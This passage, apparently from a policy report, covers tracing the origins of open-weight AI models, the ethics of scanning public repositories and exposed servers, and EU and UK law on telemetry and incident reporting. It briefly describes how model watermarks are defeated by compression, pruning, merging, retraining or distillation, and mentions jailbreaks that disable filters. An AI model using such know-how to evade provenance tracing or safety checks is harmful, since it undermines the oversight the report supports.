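Someone who finds a suspicious model or text may want to know which model it came from. Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent in a label, but they may not do so, or may not repeat the parent's rules of use. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million model repositories and found that public evidence of such restrictions halves every 1.31 steps from parent to descendant. At that rate, about a fifth remains after three steps.

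Technical methods can help when the labels are missing. Some compare two models' weights for similarities that are unlikely to arise by chance. These similarities can survive some further training, whereas a checksum changes if a single weight changes. A developer can also add a watermark before release, such as a faint pattern in the weights or a secret question that only this model answers in a certain way.

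To watermark text, the software that generates it can use a secret key to put half of all words on a list, then choose listed words slightly more often. In an unmarked text of 200 words, about 100 would be on the list, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 140 were on it, the text would almost certainly carry the watermark. The same proportion in a 20-word text message is 14 words, but 14 or more would be on the list by chance about 6% of the time, so short scam messages are hard to trace.

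People who run an open model can switch off this kind of watermark because they control the software that generates the text. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks built into the weights can become undetectable after compression, further training, pruning (removing parts of the model) or merging with another model. The 8,164 copies in the 10a Labs study had been compressed. Someone can also train a new model on the old one's answers, which may leave no trace in the weights.

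Scale is another difficulty. Checking one new upload against a registry of 2.1 million models would take 2.1 million comparisons, and if the test wrongly matched one unrelated model in 1,000, it would produce about 2,100 false matches. Methods for models with several parents are also poorly developed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. A match identifies the model but not the person who used it. The institute expects the main obstacle to be getting registries to adopt the methods. Developers have shown little interest so far. None of the reports on popular open models that Casper and colleagues examined mentions such methods.

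### Whether it is fair to observe people who never agreed

Counting public projects on GitHub or Hugging Face is much easier to justify than collecting telemetry without consent, because people who publish there choose to make their work public and expect strangers to read it. But they didn't agree to appear in a study of malicious software.

10a Labs says it used only public information and did not try to identify anyone, but its report lists account names and gives one account holder's occupation and country. That account had published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were compressed copies of altered models. The report calls these copies incidental, but a future employer who searched for the name might not notice that. The risk of such a misunderstanding is greater when an unchecked classifier labels projects as malicious.

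There is a case for naming accounts, because three of them made half of the copies and a registry needs the names to act. 10a Labs could have sent the names to Hugging Face privately and published only the figures. Outsiders would have found the study harder to check, but they could still have repeated the search.

The owners of servers exposed by mistake never chose to publish anything. Xu, Li and colleagues limited the intrusion by requesting only each server's model list and version number, at most once a day each. They sent no prompts and released only totals, not individual addresses, which attackers could have used to find targets.

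In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 exposed servers running llama.cpp, another program for running open models, and 117 of them let anyone read users' messages. Most of the 117 held only a test question or nothing. Two were often used for sexual roleplay, and UpGuard copied their messages every minute for 24 hours, collecting 952. These messages contained 108 scenarios, five of which were sexual and involved children. The characters were fictional, but this was serious misuse, and lists of models or download counts would not have revealed it.

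UpGuard's defence is that it only read what was publicly accessible on the servers and didn't interact with the models. But the people writing the messages may have been customers of a chatbot who didn't know its server was open. UpGuard already had a day's worth of their private conversations before WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) brought the leak to wider attention.

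A passer-by who sees a neighbour's front door open can reasonably look long enough to see that something is wrong and then tell the neighbour, but needs a much stronger reason to stay all day reading the letters on the table. UpGuard could have measured the leak by recording which servers returned messages and discarding the text. That would have missed the abuse, but UpGuard didn't know about the abuse when it chose to look. Using the abuse to justify reading the messages would also justify reading anybody's exposed messages in case they contained evidence of a crime. Once UpGuard had seen signs of abuse, reporting the servers to the hosting companies or the police would have been easier to defend than collecting messages for a day.

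Scans are easiest to justify when they help the people observed. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind up to 19% of the servers it found, so warning every owner directly is impossible. But ten hosting companies accounted for nearly 47% of the daily observations in the academic scan, and they know who their customers are. A researcher could privately give each company the addresses on its own network and ask it to warn the owners.

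Developers can also use registries to obtain consent. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), people must accept this Swiss open model's rules of use before downloading it from Hugging Face. The site records their acceptance, so the developers have a trace that downloaders left knowingly. But the model's licence allows anyone to share it, so a person who downloads a compressed copy from another account may never see the rules.

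## European and British law on telemetry

The EU's data-protection regulators say that a program generally needs the user's consent before it sends telemetry to its developer, even if the telemetry couldn't identify anyone. This reading of the law affects vLLM, NeMo Guardrails and GitHub CLI, which all send telemetry by default. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in February 2026. Two newer EU laws require some developers to report serious incidents and attacks, which they can do only if they find out about them.

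### The rule on reading a user's device

Article 5(3) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information already there. Consent is not needed if the only purpose of the storage or access is to transmit a communication, or if it is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. Each member state writes the directive into its own law, so the details vary.

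The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how far the rule reaches in *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023). The rule applies if four conditions are met:

1. The operation involves information, whether or not it is personal data.
2. The information is on a subscriber's or user's "terminal equipment", such as a phone, a laptop or a connected car.
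3. The device uses a publicly available communications service on a public network.
4. Somebody stores information on the device or gains access to it.

Telemetry meets the fourth condition because the EDPB counts it as access when a developer distributes software that then contacts a server over the network, even if the user's own machine produced the data. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that such a broad reading may have unintended consequences, and notes that the EDPB changed very little in the revised version of October 2024.

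The consent requirement could apply even to data that never leaves the machine. The EDPB sets no minimum for how much information is stored or for how long, and it treats a developer who instructs software to generate and store information as the one storing it. Read literally, its position could cover the counters that Go's tools keep on users' machines by default, even when uploading is off. Requiring consent for an ordinary log file would be strange, and a court might well avoid that result, for example by treating the log as part of what the user asked for.

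It is also unclear how the rule applies to servers, where most inference engines and many guardrails run. An engineer's laptop is a much clearer case. The EDPB's definition of terminal equipment includes anything connected to a public network that sends, processes or receives information, which describes a GPU server well. The EDPB also extends the protection to companies and to rented equipment. But its examples are devices that people carry, drive or watch, and the directive defines a "user" as a natural person, while an unattended server in a data centre has no obvious user of that kind. A cautious developer would assume that the rule applies to servers.

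Adding noise to a report or splitting it between two servers doesn't remove the need for consent, because the rule applies when the software reads data from the device, whatever happens to that data afterwards. noyb's complaint about Firefox was also about the lack of a choice.

### What the law accepts as consent

The ePrivacy Directive uses the definition of consent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a clear action, so silence and inactivity don't count. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Planet49 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count either. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

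Under these rules, clicking "Yes, I'd like to help" in Go's prompt is consent, while leaving vLLM's telemetry on is not. Ubuntu's 2018 screen, which had sharing already switched on, probably would not count as consent either. Typing "telemetry: on" into a guardrail's configuration file is a clear action, but an engineer who copies a sample file that already contains that line may not have noticed it.

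The directive requires the consent of the "subscriber or user", but does not specify whose decision prevails if an employee consents and the employer, who pays for the connection, would refuse. The Linux Foundation's stricter rule on telemetry addresses the same problem. For a guardrail on a company's server, the safest course is to ask an administrator authorized to share the company's data.

### When the GDPR applies as well

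The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It applies to developers outside the EU if they offer products, even free ones, to people in the EU. It doesn't protect data about companies as such, so it doesn't cover the number of GPUs in a bank's data centre.

Random identifiers and IP addresses are harder to classify. In 2016, the Court of Justice ruled that a website visitor's changing IP address can be personal data if the website has a lawful way to identify the visitor with the internet provider's help. In September 2025, it ruled that whether pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient depends on whether the recipient has means of identification that it is reasonably likely to use. A random identifier is therefore more likely to be personal data for GitHub, which has accounts for most users of its command-line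 tool, than for a small project that discards IP addresses on arrival.

A developer who handles personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is one. Another is "legitimate interests", which involves three steps:

1. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, such as finding out which versions contain a fault.
2. The data must be necessary for that purpose, so the developer can't rely on this basis if less intrusive data would work as well.
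3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. What those people would reasonably expect matters here.

People can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. In draft guidelines from 2024, the EDPB warned against treating legitimate interests as a last resort when no other basis fits, according to heise online's *EU data protection experts*. The GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, including for companies that supply security technology. A guardrail's developer could cite this, but would still have to pass the other two steps.

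Passing all three steps satisfies only the GDPR. If Article 5(3) requires consent for reading the device, a legitimate interest can't replace it.

### Three reports from a guardrail

A guardrail's developer might consider three kinds of report. The table shows how EU law would probably treat each one if the EDPB's broad reading is right.

| Report | Consent to read the device | GDPR | Main open question |
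|---|---|---|---|
| Version number and random identifier | Needed | Applies if the developer could link the report to a person | Whether a number that lasts for one run is personal data |
| Weekly count of failed checks | Needed | Applies at most to the network address | Whether the count is "strictly necessary" |
| Copy of blocked prompts | Needed from the operator | Applies to anyone identifiable in the messages | Who besides the operator would have to agree |

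If a user asks the tool to check for updates, sending the version number is plausibly necessary for that service, so it may not need separate consent. Sending an identifier for the machine is not necessary, because the server can determine that version 0.23 is out of date without it.

Under the GDPR, an identifier that changes with every run is easier to defend than a persistent one such as GitHub's device identifier. A developer has a legitimate interest in knowing which versions people use, but Go's developers compare versions without any identifier. Someone who wants a permanent identifier would have to explain why one that changes weekly, or none at all, would not be enough. The GDPR may not apply to an identifier for a bank's server, because the machine belongs to a company, but the same identifier on a freelance programmer's laptop could be personal data.

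A count of failed checks contains almost no personal information. The developer's server also receives a network address, but if the server deletes it at once, that brief use should pass the three-step test. Even if the count is not personal data at all, as Filippo Valsorda argued about Go's weekly totals, Article 5(3) still applies. The count therefore needs the same consent as a record of every command tied to a device number, so developers gain no legal advantage by choosing the count.

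The developer could argue that the count is strictly necessary because users asked for a working guardrail, and one that fails silently doesn't work. But the guardrail runs equally well when the report is off, and the count mainly helps the developer improve later versions. The EDPB's guidelines don't resolve the point because the board deliberately left the exceptions out of them.

At the hypothetical bank, the guardrail reads prompts on the bank's server and the telemetry doesn't involve the customers' phones, so any consent under Article 5(3) would come from the bank. But the blocked prompts contain the customers' personal data, and the bank can't consent on their behalf. The bank would need its own legal basis for passing the prompts to the developer, and the developer would need one for receiving them.

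Legitimate interests would almost certainly fail at the second step, necessity, because a counter or an hourly test message would reveal most faults. It would probably also fail at the third, the balancing test, since customers don't expect a company they have never heard of to read their messages. Some messages will also mention health, religion or sexuality, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The developer would normally need explicit consent for those, and can't identify them without reading the messages.

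If the bank reviewed the messages itself and sent the developer only a few examples with personal details removed, the GDPR would still apply to the bank's review. But if the bank removed those details properly, the examples the developer received would no longer identify anyone.

### The British exception for statistics

Britain kept its version of the device rule after leaving the EU, in the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added an exception for statistics, which came into force on 5 February 2026. A provider can now store or read information without consent if it meets five conditions:

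1. It provides an "information society service", which is roughly an online service.
2. Its sole purpose is to collect statistics about how people use the service, or the website or app that delivers it, in order to improve it.
3. It shares the information only with those who help it make the improvements.
4. It gives users clear and comprehensive information about the purpose.
5. It gives them a simple and free way to object, and they don't object.

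British law permits some opt-out telemetry. In *What are the exceptions*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, accepts a switch that is on by default as long as users can turn it off at any time. It gives operating-system versions and page-loading speeds as examples of acceptable statistics. The provider may collect data about individuals to produce totals, but must delete it once the totals exist. The ICO suggests daily totals as one reasonable option.

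Of the three reports, the weekly count of failed checks fits the exception best. The version number could also qualify, but an identifier that let the developer follow one installation over time would not, because the exception doesn't allow providers to track individual users. Copies of blocked prompts go well beyond statistics.

The first condition is the main difficulty for open tools. A hosted moderation service is clearly an online service, but a guardrail library downloaded and run on someone's own server may not be, since its developer provides nothing over the internet after the download. The Act defines "website" to include mobile apps and any other platform, but only if an online service reaches people through it. The ICO's guidance discusses websites and apps but not libraries, so library developers can't be sure that the exception applies to them.

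A company that puts a guardrail inside its own app is in a stronger position. For example, the maker of a homework app that runs a safety filter on pupils' phones could collect weekly failure counts under the exception and show them to the filter's developer, who could help fix the app. But according to the ICO, an outside analytics provider can only act on the service's behalf and can't combine the data with information from elsewhere, so the filter's developer could not use the counts to study faults across all its customers.

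Developers must inform users and meet the other requirements by the first time the software collects the data, so a program that sends a report on startup and documents it only on a web page would probably fail. An environment variable such as DO_NOT_TRACK is simple for an engineer who knows about it, but it is doubtful that it counts as a "simple means of objecting" for everyone else.

A developer can't rely on the statistical exception to catch people who abuse its tool. The ICO's *Key themes*, a summary of its consultations, explains that the statistical purpose must be the only one, and that a provider needs consent if the same technology also serves a purpose outside the exceptions. Statistics collected under the exception also can't be used to support decisions about a particular person. A developer could therefore rely on the exception to count blocked messages and improve a filter,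 but not to decide which accounts to close.

Another part of the Act may permit some monitoring of failures. It lists detecting technical faults "in connection with the provision of the service requested" as an example of what can be strictly necessary, and users have no right to object under that exception. The ICO interprets the exception narrowly, judging what is necessary from the user's point of view. A check that stops a hosted filter from crashing in the middle of a request might qualify, but a weekly summary for the developer's benefit is less likely to.

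The maximum fine for breaking the device rules has risen to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, according to the ICO (2026). A provider that needs no consent to read a device must still have a lawful basis under the UK GDPR for any personal data it collects.

### The EU's proposed changes

The EU is considering exceptions of its own in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the package has two parts. The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026 and didn't change the rule on reading data from devices. The part on data and privacy is still a proposal.

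The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move much of the device rule into the GDPR. The member states' governments, acting through the Council of the EU, rejected that approach on 21 October 2026 and agreed to keep the rule in the ePrivacy Directive with a longer list of exceptions. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, lists them:

- transmitting a communication
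- providing a service the user requested
- counting a service's own audience
- measuring media audiences
- technical security
- measuring adverts matched to the content of a page

The Council would allow access only if it is "solely related to and strictly necessary for" one of these purposes, and would attach further conditions to each. None of the six purposes covers finding faults in general. Counting installations might qualify as audience measurement if the tool is an online service, and counting failed jailbreak checks might qualify as technical security. Both readings would be open to challenge because the categories were written with websites and apps in mind.

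The Commission's version would have moved the rule into the GDPR only where the user is a natural person and the information leads to the processing of personal data. Anonymous counts and reports from companies would have stayed under the old Article 5(3), with its two narrow exceptions. A developer could therefore have had more freedom to read personal data from someone's laptop than to collect an anonymous total. The Council's version applies the same exceptions to all information.

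White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council also wants to add standards for pseudonymised data while keeping the GDPR's definition of personal data. Those standards could clarify when a random identifier counts as personal data.

None of this is law, so in December 2026 developers still have to follow the existing rule. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February 2027 and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text.

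### Incident reporting under the AI Act

Although privacy law discourages developers from collecting data, the EU's AI Act gives some of them reasons to learn more about how their models are used. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

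Open-weight models are not exempt from the incident duty. The Act spares developers of free, open-source models some paperwork, but not if a model has systemic risk. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. It covers only the developers of very large models, so it does not apply to the maker of an ordinary guardrail library.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to monitor their models after release. The methods it suggests include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding bugs, privacy-preserving logging, and watching code repositories, malware and public forums. To identify serious incidents, signatories review sources such as police reports, news stories and incident databases, and make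 it easy for users and downstream companies to report problems. Meta declined to sign, but developers who don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

Most of these methods work without telemetry. Developers can log use on their own hosted services, and the other methods depend on public traces or on people who come forward. The Code treats open weights differently in a few places. For example, signatories must choose safeguards that suit how they distribute the model, and protecting the weights from theft no longer makes sense once anyone can download them. The Code does not require developers to add tracking to downloaded copies.

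The Act also gives no permission to do so. It leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in force, so a developer can't cite Article 55 as a reason to skip consent. Under the GDPR, a legal duty can be a basis for handling personal data, but only for data needed to fulfil that duty, and reporting incidents doesn't require copying everyone's prompts.

A smaller developer can lose its open-source exemption by collecting too much personal data. The Act's preamble excludes software that makes money from personal data, and it counts using such data as making money unless the sole purpose is to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. On this reading, a developer can probably collect telemetry about crashes and keep the exemption, but would lose it by using telemetry for marketing.

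### Vulnerability reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies sell or otherwise supply commercially. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. Most of the other requirements start in December 2027. The table compares the Act's deadlines with those in the Code of Practice.

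| Event | Source of the duty | First report due after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product | Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours |
| Severe incident affecting the product's security | Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours |
| Model involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Code of Practice | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Code of Practice | 5 days |
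| Model involved in a death | Code of Practice | 10 days |
| Model involved in other serious harm | Code of Practice | 15 days |

For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send a first warning, then a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Many open tools are exempt, because the Act doesn't apply to open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise. Foundations and other organisations that support open software for commercial use have lighter duties. It is less clear which rules apply to a free guardrail from a company that sells related products. It is also unclear whether model weights count as software, since the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers.

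It is also uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act. One that exploits a coding error to switch off a filter probably does, but one that only uses persuasive wording to make a model misbehave is harder to fit into the definition. A check that fails open is a weakness from the start, but the manufacturer has to report it within 24 hours only once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it.

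The Act comes closest to requiring telemetry in its list of security features for products. From December 2027, products will generally have to record relevant internal activity, such as changes to data or functions, and let users opt out of this recording. This is closer to tracing than to telemetry, because the manufacturer doesn't have to receive the records. The same list requires products to process only the data they need.

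### What a developer who cannot see incidents must do

The reporting deadlines in both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act start when a developer becomes aware of an event, so a developer isn't late in reporting an attack on a private server if it doesn't know the attack happened. But it can't avoid finding out, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to keep track of incidents, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide a contact address and a policy for handling vulnerability reports.

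The developer of a large open-weight model therefore needs to give users and hosting companies an easy way to report harm, read what security researchers and the press publish about the model, and assign somebody to judge each report quickly. In the LAMEHUG case, for example, Alibaba received none of the malware's requests, but CERT-UA published its findings. If a model with systemic risk contributed to serious harm in a similar attack, a public report like that could start the countdown to the developer's deadline.

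A developer that also hosts its model has less excuse for missing an incident, since its own logs may contain the evidence. It could also use contracts to require other companies that host the model commercially to report serious incidents, which they could usually do without sharing customers' messages.

Deadlines that start when a developer becomes aware of a problem create an incentive not to monitor. A guardrail developer with good failure counters is more likely to notice a problem, and therefore to face a 24-hour deadline, than one that collects no data. The effect is probably small, because a rise in timeouts alone is not reliable evidence of an attack. But a developer that adds counters should decide in advance who will check them, because an alarm on a dashboard nobody reads could later raise the question of when the company became aware of the problem.
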